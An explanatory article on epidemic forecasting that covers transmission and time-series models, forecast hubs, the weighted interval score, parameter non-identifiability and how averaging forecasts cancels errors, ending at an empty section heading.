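# Why ensembles of epidemic forecasting models can be more robust than single models

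## What is an ensemble forecast of an epidemic, and how is it judged?

An ensemble forecast of an epidemic combines the forecasts of several models into one. The models usually come from separate research teams and predict the same quantity, such as the number of COVID-19 deaths a country will report in each of the next four weeks. Meteorologists and economists combined forecasts long before epidemiologists did. Epidemiologists adopted the practice through work on influenza and dengue, and it became routine during the COVID-19 pandemic.

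A component model is a model whose forecast goes into an ensemble. Each one relies on assumptions about how the coming weeks will resemble past ones, and these assumptions differ greatly between kinds of model.

### Transmission models

A transmission model represents how infection passes between people. The simplest in common use, SIR, divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infectious (I) and the recovered. Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*, used it as one of ten component models for three COVID-19 waves in the United States. Its core is

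$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S I}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dC}{dt} = \rho\,\frac{\beta S I}{N}.$$

The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. Multiplying it by the fraction S/N lowers that number as fewer people remain susceptible. Infectious people recover at rate γ, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. C is the running total of reported cases, and the reporting rate ρ is the share of infections that are reported. The modeller must also supply the number of people infectious on the first day.

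The R in the model's name stands for the recovered group, but elsewhere R means the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects. One infectious person infects βS/N others per day for 1/γ days, so R = βS/(γN). Infections rise while R is above 1 and fall once it drops below 1. With β at 0.4 per day and γ at 0.2 per day, R starts at 2, and infections start to fall when half the population is no longer susceptible.

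In this basic version, nothing else can make the curve change direction. The model assumes that the population is closed and mixes evenly, and that β, γ and ρ keep the values fitted to the calibration window, the past data used to set them. A lockdown, a new variant or a change in testing affects the forecast only if the modeller changes a parameter or lets it vary over time.

SEIR adds a group E of people who have caught the infection but cannot yet pass it on:

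$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S I}{N}, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \kappa E, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \kappa E - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dC}{dt} = \kappa\rho E.$$

Here 1/κ is the average wait between catching the infection and becoming infectious. For the same β and γ, the reproduction number is the same as in SIR, but an epidemic grows more slowly because each round of infection takes longer. The assumption about the future is also the same.

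### Autoregressive models and exponential smoothing

An autoregressive model has no infected people in it. It predicts a series, such as daily reported cases, from the series' own recent values. Karami and colleagues included a small one, ARIMA(1,1,0). The three numbers mean that it uses one past value, works on day-to-day changes instead of the counts themselves, and has no terms for past forecast errors. If D is the daily count and ΔD the change from the day before, then

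$$\Delta D_t = c + \phi_1\,\Delta D_{t-1} + \epsilon_t ,$$

where ε is random noise. Today's change is a constant plus a fraction φ₁ of yesterday's change.

The constant, c, determines the long-run forecast. Suppose cases rose from 900 to 1,000 yesterday, φ₁ is 0.5 and c is zero. The model predicts further rises of 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, and the forecast levels off at 1,100. If c is not zero, the forecast eventually follows a straight line whose slope is the average change in the past data (R-bloggers, *Constants and ARIMA models in R*). Neither version of the model can produce an epidemic peak by itself.

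Exponential smoothing works from weighted averages in which recent days count most. Holt's method keeps two of them, a level ℓ and a trend b, and updates both each day:

$$\ell_t = \alpha D_t + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1}), \qquad b_t = \beta(\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}) + (1-\beta)\,b_{t-1}.$$

In these equations α and β are smoothing parameters between 0 and 1 and are unrelated to transmission. If the last observation is on day m, the forecast for h days later is ℓₘ + h·bₘ, a straight line. Holt's method assumes that the current trend will continue indefinitely, but trends in epidemics never last long. *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* describes a version that damps erratic trends. On 1,001 test series, the damped version was more accurate than models with a straight-line trend, particularly for forecasts far ahead.

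The same two days of data can therefore lead to very different forecasts. The table continues the invented example, in which cases rose from 900 to 1,000, and adds the naive rule that cases will stay at their latest value.

| Model | What it carries forward | Forecast for day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | the latest count | 1,000 |
| ARIMA(1,1,0), with φ₁ = 0.5 and c = 0 | a shrinking share of the latest change | 1,100 |
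| Holt's method, with a trend of 100 a day | the latest trend | 2,000 |
| SIR, early in an epidemic | the latest rate of growth | about 2,870 |

The highest forecast is almost three times the lowest, and two days of counts give no means of choosing between them.

### Two kinds of ensemble

The word "ensemble" comes from weather forecasting, where it first meant many runs of one model from slightly different starting states. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small error in the measured starting state grows until the forecast is worthless. Meteorologists therefore used the spread of the results to estimate the uncertainty. The main European and American weather centres began producing such forecasts in 1992. Forecasters also vary uncertain parameters within a model, and some combine models with different structures.

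Epidemiologists use both designs and call both ensembles, but they differ in an important way. A single-model ensemble consists of many runs of one model with different parameters, starting values or fitting data. Karami and colleagues made 300 noisy copies of each calibration window by randomly changing each day's count, typically by 20%, and then refitted each model to every copy. The 300 resulting SIR curves are a single-model ensemble. Their spread shows how much noise in the data can change the fitted parameters and hence the forecast. But anything important that the SIR equations leave out is missing from all 300 curves.

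From here on, "ensemble" means a multi-model ensemble, which combines forecasts from models with different equations, unless stated otherwise. The simplest example in the same study is the equally weighted average of all ten models. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of five decades of research, lists three sources of uncertainty that make it risky to select one best model: the data, the parameters and the form of the model. Reruns of a single model can represent uncertainty in the data and the parameters. Only a set of different models can represent uncertainty in form, and only to the extent that those models differ.

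Multi-model ensembles come from a research tradition separate from meteorology. Wang and colleagues trace the idea to Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the truth. Its modern form dates from *The Combination of Forecasts*, a 1969 paper by J. M. Bates and Clive Granger (reprinted in Ghysels, Swanson and Watson, 2010). Bates and Granger combined two separate sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using the past errors of each. The combined set could have a lower mean squared error than either original.

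### Quantiles, horizons and forecast hubs

Hospitals have to plan for a bad week as well as a likely one, so epidemic forecasts usually come as a set of quantiles rather than a single number. A quantile is a value below which the forecast puts a stated share of the probability. If the 0.9 quantile for next week's deaths is 120, the forecast gives a 90% chance of fewer than about 120 deaths. The 0.5 quantile is the median. Two quantiles whose levels are equally far from 0.5 bound a central interval. For example, the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles bound the 80% interval.

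Earlier influenza and dengue forecasting challenges in the United States asked for probabilities in fixed bins rather than quantiles. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain that bins suited COVID-19 badly because counts varied so much between places and months that nobody could sensibly define the bins in advance. Quantiles work at any scale. The COVID-19 projects used 23 quantiles, at levels from 0.01 to 0.99, which give a median and eleven central intervals.

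Each forecast also has a horizon, which is how far ahead it predicts, usually one to four weeks. Longer outlooks are often scenario projections, which describe what would happen under a given assumption, such as a particular level of vaccination, whereas a forecast predicts what will be observed.

A forecast hub is a project that collects forecasts from many teams in one format, scores them and combines them. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) traces the design to climate modelling, by way of the dengue and influenza projects. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub opened in April 2020 as a partnership between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*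 (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) counts four models forecasting deaths at the start of its study period and an average of 41 a week in the first ten months of 2021. A European hub followed in March 2021 with funding from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control. It covered cases and deaths in 32 countries, and anyone could take part. Hubs were still in use in 2024–25, when one set of shared software supported more than a dozen of them, according to *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026).

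Hubs provide useful evidence because teams submit forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, and the hub keeps a dated copy. Teams therefore can't tune the models behind those forecasts after the event, which is the most common flaw in forecasting research. The forecasts are still not fully comparable. The US hub asked teams to allow for every way in which policy and behaviour might change, but Cramer and colleagues report that most models made predictions that held only under particular assumptions about policy, behaviour and the virus. Of the 28 models they evaluated, seven explicitly assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period.

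Hubs also run a baseline model, a naive forecast that other models are expected to beat. The US version sets its median at the latest weekly count and derives its uncertainty from past week-to-week changes. The European version also holds the latest value constant, with uncertainty that widens as the horizon lengthens. A model that cannot outscore the baseline is no more useful as a forecast than assuming the latest count will persist.

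### The interval score and the weighted interval score

A good interval is narrow and contains the outcome. Bracher and colleagues recommend a score that charges for failure on both counts. For a central interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, and an outcome y, the interval score is

$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u),$$

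where each **1** equals 1 if the condition in its brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Take an 80% interval of 80 to 120 deaths, so that α is 0.2, and suppose that 130 people die. The width costs 40. The outcome lies 10 above the interval, and each unit of the miss costs 2/0.2 = 10, so the penalty is 100 and the score 140. A vaguer forecast of 60 to 140 would have scored 80 and won. Had 110 people died, the narrow interval would have scored 40 and the wide one still 80.

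The multiplier 2/α gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Raising the upper end of an interval by one unit always adds one point for width, but it removes 2/α points of penalty whenever the outcome lies above the interval. These effects balance on average when the probability of such an outcome is α/2, which is 10% for an 80% interval. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by placing the upper end at the quantile they believe in, and the same holds for the lower end. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

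The weighted interval score (WIS) extends the idea to the whole set of quantiles. With median m and K intervals,

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

Suppose the forecast above consisted only of its 80% interval and a median of 100. An outcome of 130 would give (0.5 × 30 + 0.1 × 140)/1.5, or about 19.3. A forecaster who claimed certainty by putting every quantile at 100 would have scored 30, the size of the error. The WIS is thus a form of absolute error, in the same units as the data, except that admitting uncertainty can lower it. It also splits into a part for width and separate penalties for forecasts that were too high or too low. The labels on those penalties can be confusing. In an example from Cramer and colleagues, a 50% interval of 40 to 60 and an outcome of 30 score 20 + 40 = 60. They call the 40 a penalty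 for underprediction, although the forecast was too high.

The hubs compute the WIS from all eleven intervals. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater data, calls this practice the de facto standard in the field. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the same eleven intervals and also reports the 80% interval by itself.

The choice of score affects which forecasts count as bad failures. The main alternative, the logarithmic score, depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, and the penalty is infinite if that probability was zero. The WIS takes into account how far the forecast was from the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast centred on about 60 with a narrower one centred on about 80, when the outcome is 190. The lower forecast gets the better logarithmic score, because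 its wider spread makes 190 slightly less implausible. The higher forecast gets the better WIS (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better), because its quantiles are closer to 190. The WIS ranking seems right for a hospital planning how many beds it needs. Bracher and colleagues concede that the harsher logarithmic score may be more suitable where a single misguided forecast would have very serious consequences.

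The WIS is measured in units of cases or deaths, so large states and severe weeks dominate any average of it. Bracher and colleagues defend this by arguing that predicting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse mistake than predicting 2 when 4 occur. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, which assesses forecasts of influenza hospital admissions in the United States, repeats its analysis on a logarithmic scale so that large counts do not dominate the results.

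### Coverage and relative WIS

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecast's stated interval. Over many forecasts, 95% intervals should contain the outcome about 95% of the time. If they contain it only 70% of the time, the forecaster is overconfident. If 50% intervals contain it 70% of the time, the forecaster is too cautious. High coverage doesn't by itself make a forecast useful, because a sufficiently wide interval covers everything. Coverage is also an average, so a model can reach 95% over a year and still miss in most states during the same three weeks of a surge.

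Average WIS is also hard to compare between models because teams do not all forecast the same places and weeks. A team that covers only small states in quiet months will have a low average WIS regardless of its skill. Relative WIS corrects for this by comparing models in pairs. For each pair, the evaluator takes the targets that both models forecast and divides one model's average WIS by the other's. The evaluator then takes the geometric mean of each model's ratios and divides it by the baseline model's geometric mean, so that the baseline scores 1. A relative WIS of 0.8 means roughly 20% less error than the baseline, after adjusting for the difficulty of the targets.

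Relative WIS depends on the baseline. Sherratt and colleagues use the persistence forecast and note that there is no obvious right choice for epidemics. *EpiFlow* uses an ARIMA model. A relative WIS of 0.8 in one study may therefore represent more or less skill than 0.8 in another.

### Three meanings of "robust"

Claims that ensembles are robust can mean three different things, and later sections test each of them.

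In one sense, a forecast is robust if it changes little when an assumption changes. A modeller can test this by altering a parameter, shortening the calibration window or dropping a component model, then measuring how far the forecast moves. This test doesn't compare the forecast with actual outcomes, so it doesn't measure accuracy. For example, the baseline model has no transmission rate, so errors in estimating one can't affect it, but its forecasts still lag behind every surge.

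"Robust" can also mean rarely among the worst. Average scores are a poor guide here, because a few excellent forecasts can offset a few terrible ones. Cramer and colleagues therefore rank all the models that forecast a given target and rescale the rank r among n models to

$$1 - \frac{r-1}{n-1},$$

so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Fifth place among 21 gives 0.8. The lower end of a model's record then shows how often it came near the bottom. This is close to what Shandross and colleagues have in mind when they write that ensembles are typically more consistent than individual models without always beating the best one. The measure is purely relative: when every model misses a surge, one of them still ranks first.

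The remaining sense is calibration, which means that the stated uncertainty matches the errors that occur. Coverage tests this, ideally in periods of rapid change as well as over the whole record. Intervals can pass the test and still be too wide to guide any decision. Even a model that usually ranks near the top can fail if its intervals are too narrow.

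## Why does a single model's forecast depend so much on its parameters?

Infections multiply, so a small error in the estimated growth rate becomes a large error a few weeks later. Early in an SIR epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, which keeps S/N close to 1. The equation for infectious people then reduces to

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx (\beta-\gamma)\,I, \qquad I(t) \approx I(0)\,e^{rt}, \qquad r = \beta-\gamma = \frac{R-1}{D}.$$

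Here r is the daily growth rate and D is the average infectious period, 1/γ. The last step uses R = β/γ. The table gives the factor by which infections multiply for three values of R, assuming D is 5 days.

| R | Growth rate r, per day | After 7 days | After 14 days | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.02 | 1.15 | 1.32 | 1.75 |
| 1.2 | 0.04 | 1.32 | 1.75 | 3.06 |
| 1.3 | 0.06 | 1.52 | 2.32 | 5.37 |

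A district with 1,000 new infections a day would have 1,750 a day after four weeks if R is 1.1, and 5,370 if R is 1.3. The larger R exceeds the smaller by only 18%, but the forecast is three times as high. More generally, overestimating R by ΔR multiplies the forecast for h days ahead by

$$e^{h\,\Delta R/D}.$$

With a five-day infectious period, overestimating R by 0.1 inflates a one-week forecast by 15% and a four-week forecast by 75%. When R is close to 1, the same error can change the forecast from a decline to a rise.

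A forecast is just as sensitive to its parameters when modellers take them from outside sources instead of fitting them to case counts. In *Short-Term Statistical Forecasts of COVID-19 Infections in India*, Singh, Drews and colleagues (2020) ran an SIR model with β set at 0.1152 per day. They chose a recovery time of four weeks, citing a World Health Organization range of two to six weeks. With β held at their value, the early growth formula gives a 3.4-fold rise over 28 days for a two-week recovery, 9.3-fold for four weeks and 12.9-fold for six. The corresponding values of R are 1.6, 3.2 and 4.8. Singh and colleagues offered the SIR results for academic discussion only and strongly discouraged using them for planning.

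### Different parameters, the same early curve

Fitting the parameters to local data seems the obvious remedy. The difficulty is that early case counts contain too little information to determine them all. With a reporting rate of ρ, SIR predicts that the number of new reported cases per day will be about

$$\rho\beta I(0)\,e^{(\beta-\gamma)t}.$$

On a logarithmic scale, the early curve is a straight line with slope β − γ and a height that depends on the product ρβI(0). The modeller has four unknowns, β, γ, ρ and I(0), and any combination with the same β − γ and the same ρβI(0) produces the same early curve.

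Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability and distinguish two forms. A model is structurally non-identifiable if several parameter sets would fit even perfect data equally well. It is practically non-identifiable if perfect data would single out one set but the available data do not. *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models* (2025) lists noise and errors in the model itself among the causes of practical non-identifiability.

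Two invented parameter sets show the consequences. Both start with the same number of infectious people and produce the same early case counts.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β, per day | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Infectious period, days | 5 | 10 |
| Share of infections reported | 20% | 30% |
| R at the start | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Early growth rate, per day | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share of population infectious at the peak | 6% | 15% |
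| Share of population eventually infected | 58% | 80% |
| Reported cases in total, as a share of population | 12% | 24% |

The curves separate once a noticeable part of the population has been infected. When reported cases reach 3% of the population, set A implies that 15% have been infected and that growth has slowed to 5.5% a day. Set B implies that 10% have been infected and that growth has slowed to 8% a day. By then, a hospital would have to plan for very different peaks under the two sets. A policy change can separate the curves much sooner. If new restrictions cut β by 40%, R falls to 0.9 in set A and infections decline, but R falls only to 1.2 in set B and infections keep rising.

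In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) examined the problem by simulating an epidemic in a population of ten million with β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07, which makes R 3 at the start. They added random errors to the daily counts and refitted the model, and did this 1,000 times. The fitted values of β and γ lay close to a line on which β − γ is constant. Along that line the estimate of R ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the data extended past the point at which half the population had been infected. The errors had a standard deviation of about 32,000 cases a day throughout the epidemic, which was large enough to obscure the early counts, and cleaner data would narrow the range of estimates.

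The same team fitted an SIR model to New York City's reported cases from 29 February to 14 March 2020. Nobody knew what share of infections the city was detecting, so they repeated the fit for several assumed reporting rates.

| Assumed reporting rate | Fitted β | Fitted γ | β − γ | Estimated R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.69 | 19.03 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 5% | 4.82 | 4.22 | 0.60 | 1.14 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.58 | 0.62 | 1.39 |
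| 25% | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 3.58 |

The growth rate hardly changes, even though β varies more than twentyfold. The product of β and the reporting rate also stays within a narrow band, roughly 0.2 to 0.3, as the formula for the early curve predicts. In the standard SIR model, the share z of people eventually infected satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz). If nothing else changed, about 6% of New Yorkers would catch the virus under the parameters in the top row, and about 97% under those in the bottom row.

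The top row is not believable, because a γ of 19 per day would mean people were infectious for little more than an hour. Melikechi and colleagues note this and recommend using outside knowledge of the infectious period. That knowledge helps a great deal, but it comes from clinical studies, which may not exist early in a new epidemic. They also concede that testing was expanding during those two weeks, which makes a constant reporting rate doubtful.

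Real epidemics in other countries gave similar results. *What Can We Estimate From Fatality and Infectious Case Data* (Ahmetolan, Bilge and colleagues, 2020) fitted SIR to cumulative cases in ten countries up to 18 April 2020. It rescaled the counts so that only the shape of the curve mattered, tried values of R from 1.5 to 10 and infectious periods from 2 to 30 days, and kept every run that came within 5% of the data. For China alone, about 3,000 runs passed. In all ten countries, the best-fitting pairs of values lay along a curve instead of clustering around a point. In China, where the first wave had ended, the error was clearly lowest at an R of about 3 and an infectious period of about 9 days. In countries still mid-wave, the data did not determine either value but gave a much firmer estimate of when infections would peak.

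*Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) likewise found that R and the final size of an outbreak were often poorly identified, while the initial growth rate and the timing and height of the peak were better identified. This partly helps forecasts of one to four weeks, which depend mainly on the current growth rate, so modellers who disagree widely about R can still agree about next week. Estimates of quantities that surveillance doesn't observe are more affected by poorly identified parameters. Gallo, Frasca and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*, therefore extend the analysis to such quantities, including the number of people infected without symptoms, which modellers can obtain only from the model.

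More data eventually make parameter estimates more precise, but the amount needed depends on which parameters are unknown. In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) measured the ratio of the upper to the lower end of each parameter's 95% interval as they lengthened the calibration window. When they estimated only β in SIR, a short stretch of early growth was enough to bring the ratio below ten. Estimating β and γ together took longer. In SEIR, where the time between infection and infectiousness was also unknown, they needed between 30 and 70 daily observations, depending on the type of noise. The calibration window could be considerably shorter when counts of people currently infectious and recovered were available.

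They also fitted an SEIR model with unreported infections to the 1918 influenza epidemic in San Francisco. Assuming the simplest random noise, the upper limit for the reporting rate was 1.8 times the lower after 20 days, and the two were within about 2% of each other after 63 days. When they allowed for more erratic counts, the lower limit for the recovery rate fell to zero at 63 days, so even data from the whole epidemic did not determine that parameter precisely. How precise a fit appears therefore depends partly on the modeller's assumptions about noise.

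### The calibration window and the trend it carries forward

A longer calibration window averages out more noise, but it also includes older data that may no longer apply. Suppose daily counts have independent random errors of about 20%, and a modeller estimates the growth rate by fitting a straight line to their logarithms. With 14 days of data, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.026 per day. For a five-day infectious period, this means ±0.13 in R, enough to double or halve a four-week forecast. With 28 days of data, the margin shrinks to ±0.009 per day, and the four-week forecast is uncertain by a factor of about 1.3.

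Now suppose that R was 1.3 for the first two of those four weeks and 0.9 for the last two. The 28-day fit averages the two periods to an R of 1.1 and predicts that infections will rise by 75% over the next four weeks, when at the current R they would fall by 43%. The margin of error is narrow despite this mistake, because its calculation assumes a constant growth rate. A fit to the last 14 days would give the right R on average, but with a margin wide enough to include continued growth. No window length avoids both errors, and the best compromise depends on how recently transmission changed, which the modeller does not know.

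Autoregressive models have no transmission rate, but their forecasts also depend on the choice of calibration window. The long-run slope of an ARIMA(1,1,0) forecast is the average daily change in cases over that window. If cases fell by 20 a day for a month and then rose by 40 a day for a month, calibrating on both months gives a slope of 10 a day, while calibrating on only the second gives 40. Over four weeks, the first slope raises the forecast of daily cases by about 280 and the second by about 1,120.

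Holt's method uses a smoothing constant instead of a sharp cut-off. Suppose that daily cases had been rising by 100 a day, then fell by 50 a day for three days to 2,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the level always equals the latest count, so that only the trend's smoothing constant affects the forecast.

| Smoothing constant for the trend | Trend carried forward | Forecast for 28 days ahead |
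|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | up 59 a day | about 3,660 |
| 0.5 | down 31 a day | about 1,125 |
| 0.9 | down 50 a day | about 600 |

The low constant is the better choice if the fall came from a reporting delay, and the high constant is better if the wave has turned, but three days of counts are too few to tell which happened. Forecasting software usually picks the constant that would have produced the smallest errors over the calibration window, so the choice depends on whether that window contained many real turns or mostly noise.

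### Ten countries, two models and many fits

Drews, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based ensembles*, tested this sensitivity on COVID-19 data from the United States, India, Brazil, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain, Argentina and Colombia. They used counts of active infections from 22 January to 28 November 2020, and stopped there because vaccination would have complicated the comparison in 2021. They forecast retrospectively, training each model on one stretch of data and checking it against a later one.

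One of their two models was the basic SIR. They fitted it 25 times for each country, each time to about a month of data, starting with May 2020 and moving the window forward by a week. This gave 25 pairs of β and γ per country, each from a particular phase of the local epidemic. The other model was Holt-Winters, which adds a repeating seasonal pattern to the level and trend of Holt's method. They trained it on 120 days of data and used it to forecast the next 60.

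The fits from different windows gave very different forecasts. In nearly every country and period, at least a few forecasts from one model or the other stayed somewhat accurate for the full 60 days, while others got the direction of the epidemic wrong. The SIR equations were the same in every fit, so the differences among the SIR forecasts came from β and γ. These results directly support Drews and colleagues' conclusion that individual predictions are highly sensitive to parameter assumptions.

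They also averaged SIR forecasts. Each week they took the mean of the predictions from the five most recent fits, and they measured its relative error up to 35 days ahead. The average was generally accurate only up to a few weeks ahead. They suggest about 20 days as a reasonable limit, with a relative error of around 20%. In some cases the average did comparably well for 30 to 35 days, and in others it failed within two weeks. The 20-day limit fits the growth formula. With a five-day infectious period, a forecaster must know R to within about 0.05 to keep the error within 20% after 20 days.

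Errors were largest for Italy and Argentina, where they approached 40–50%. None of the models' forecasts came close to Italy's steep rise in the autumn of 2020. Inconsistent records in the training data caused much of the error in Argentina. For the United Kingdom and the United States, neither the individual SIR fits nor their average followed the observed rates of change well, and Holt-Winters was only slightly better. Forecasts for Russia agreed fairly well with the data in two periods and very poorly in the next. Neither SIR nor Holt-Winters was clearly better across the ten countries.

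The 20-day figure should be read with some caution. Drews and colleagues also tried training windows of two to three weeks, but these rarely improved short-term accuracy much and often made the fitting unstable. It was sensible to choose a month after these trials, but a team forecasting in real time could not have checked that choice against the outcome. The quantity Drews and colleagues forecast also depends on how each country recorded recoveries and infections.

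Drews and colleagues state that they used single-model ensembles, although the study's title could be read otherwise. Every forecast in the average came from SIR. They compared SIR with Holt-Winters but did not combine the two. They also state that their design implicitly assumes that accuracy depends mainly on the estimated parameters and not on the form of the model. The results therefore show that parameter choices matter, and suggest that averaging over calibration windows is a decent way to avoid relying on a single window. They are not evidence that combining different models works better than using one.

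In *A Novel Approach for Predicting Epidemiological Forecasting Parameters Based on Real-Time Signals*, Molinas, Quilodrán Casas and colleagues (2023) cite the ten-country study for the sensitivity of individual models to their parameters. In the next sentence, they state without a citation that an ensemble approach showed higher robustness and flexibility. Only the first statement rests on the ten-country study, though a reader could easily assume both do.

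### Errors that refitting cannot show

Reruns of one model can show parameter uncertainty but not structural uncertainty, which is doubt about the equations themselves. A standard formula for variance shows why. If Y is the future number of cases and M is the model, the total variance of Y divides into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid M)\big]}_{\text{within models}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_M\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid M]\big)}_{\text{between models}}.$$

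The within-model part of a forecast's uncertainty includes uncertainty about parameters and the randomness of the epidemic itself. The between-model part measures how much the average forecasts of different models disagree. With only one model, the between-model part is zero, even if the modeller should be very uncertain about the equations. Running that model 30,000 times instead of 300 gives a better estimate of the within-model part but leaves the between-model part at zero.

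Fitted parameters can be badly misleading when a model leaves out a lockdown. Suppose that the infectious period is known, early growth implies an R of 2, and a city's lockdown stops the rise in infections when 1% of the population has tested positive. In an SIR model with constant β, infections can peak only when half the population is no longer susceptible. To match the observed peak, the modeller must conclude that only about one infection in fifty was reported. The fitted curve can still resemble the observed rise and fall, and it predicts that the epidemic will burn out. If the city actually detected one infection in five, only 5% of people have been infected, and lifting the restrictions would return R to 1.9.

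Refitting this model to noisy copies of the data would produce slightly different reporting rates, nearly all close to one in fifty. The forecasts would agree, and more data from the same wave could make them agree more closely. They would agree because they all assume that only a shortage of susceptible people can end a wave.

A parameter estimate can have a narrow interval that misses the true value, even when the model's equations are correct. Karami and colleagues tested this by generating artificial data from each model and fitting the same model back to it. With the longest data window, 104 of 135 parameter estimates had tight intervals, with the upper limit less than about 1.26 times the lower. Yet in 27 of those 104 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time. Karami and colleagues expect misspecified models, reporting delays and changes in surveillance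 to worsen the problem in real applications.

Refitting the model over successive time windows can hint at a problem. If the estimate of β keeps drifting by more than noise would explain, then β is not constant and the basic SIR model is wrong in that respect. But the drift does not identify the process missing from the model. People may have changed their behaviour, a new variant may have arrived, or testing may have expanded, and each has different implications for the next month.

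*Model distinguishability and inference robustness in mechanisms of cholera transmission* (2016) tests how model structure affects forecasts, using five models that differ in how cholera spreads and how immunity fades. The researchers simulated 100-day epidemics from each model, added noise, fitted the candidate models to the first 10, 30 or 50 days, and used each fit to forecast the remaining days. Because they knew which model had generated the data, they could see how well forecasts did with the wrong equations as well as with the wrong parameters. They applied the same procedure to a 2006 cholera outbreak in Angola, where the true parameters were unknown.

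## How can combining forecasts cancel their errors?

Averaging two forecasts reduces the error when one is too high and the other too low. For the district with 1,000 new infections a day, the four-week forecasts of 1,750 (with R at 1.1) and 5,370 (with R at 1.3) average 3,560. If R is actually 1.2, the outcome is 3,060, which is much closer to the average than to either forecast. How much of the error cancels depends on how similar the models' errors are.

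### The error-ambiguity decomposition

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, gave an exact account of this cancellation for squared errors. They were working with groups of neural networks, but the algebra holds for any set of numerical forecasts. Suppose that K models forecast the same outcome y. (In the formula for the WIS, K counted intervals. From here on it counts models.) Let xᵢ be the forecast of model i and x̄ the average of all K forecasts. Each model's error is the sum of its distance from the average and the error of the average itself:

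$$x_i - y = (x_i - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x} - y).$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$(x_i - y)^2 = (x_i - \bar{x})^2 + (\bar{x} - y)^2 + 2(x_i - \bar{x})(\bar{x} - y).$$

The next step is to average this over the models. The last term disappears, because the distances above and below the average sum to zero. The middle term is the same for every model. Rearranging leaves

$$(\bar{x} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(x_i - y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(x_i - \bar{x})^2 .$$

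The squared error of the average forecast equals the models' average squared error minus their average squared distance from the average forecast. Krogh and Vedelsby call this second term the ambiguity. It measures how much the models disagree and cannot be negative, so the average forecast's squared error is never larger than the models' average squared error. The same is true of a weighted average if the weights are positive and sum to one.

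Suppose that three models forecast 80, 100 and 150 deaths, and that 120 people die. The average forecast is 110.

| Forecast | Squared error | Squared distance from 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,600 | 900 |
| 100 | 400 | 100 |
| 150 | 900 | 1,600 |
| Mean of the column | 966.7 | 866.7 |

The difference, 966.7 − 866.7 = 100, is the square of the average forecast's error of 10. In this case, the average is closer to the outcome than any of the three models' forecasts.

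The ambiguity does not depend on the outcome, so a forecast hub can calculate it on the day the forecasts arrive. The models' average squared error must be at least as large as the ambiguity, because the difference between them is the squared error of the average forecast, which cannot be negative. If the models disagree widely, their errors must therefore be large on average. But close agreement does not show that their errors are small, because, as Krogh and Vedelsby point out, the models may all be wrong in the same way.

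A given amount of disagreement also doesn't guarantee a good average. If 160 people had died, the ambiguity would still be 866.7, but the average squared error would be 3,366.7 and the average forecast would miss by 50, while the model that forecast 150 would miss by only 10. Adding disagreement can even make the average forecast less accurate. With 120 deaths, changing the highest forecast from 150 to 300 raises the ambiguity to about 9,867, but it also raises the average squared error to about 11,467. The new average of 160 misses by 40 instead of 10.

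### Forecasts on both sides of the outcome

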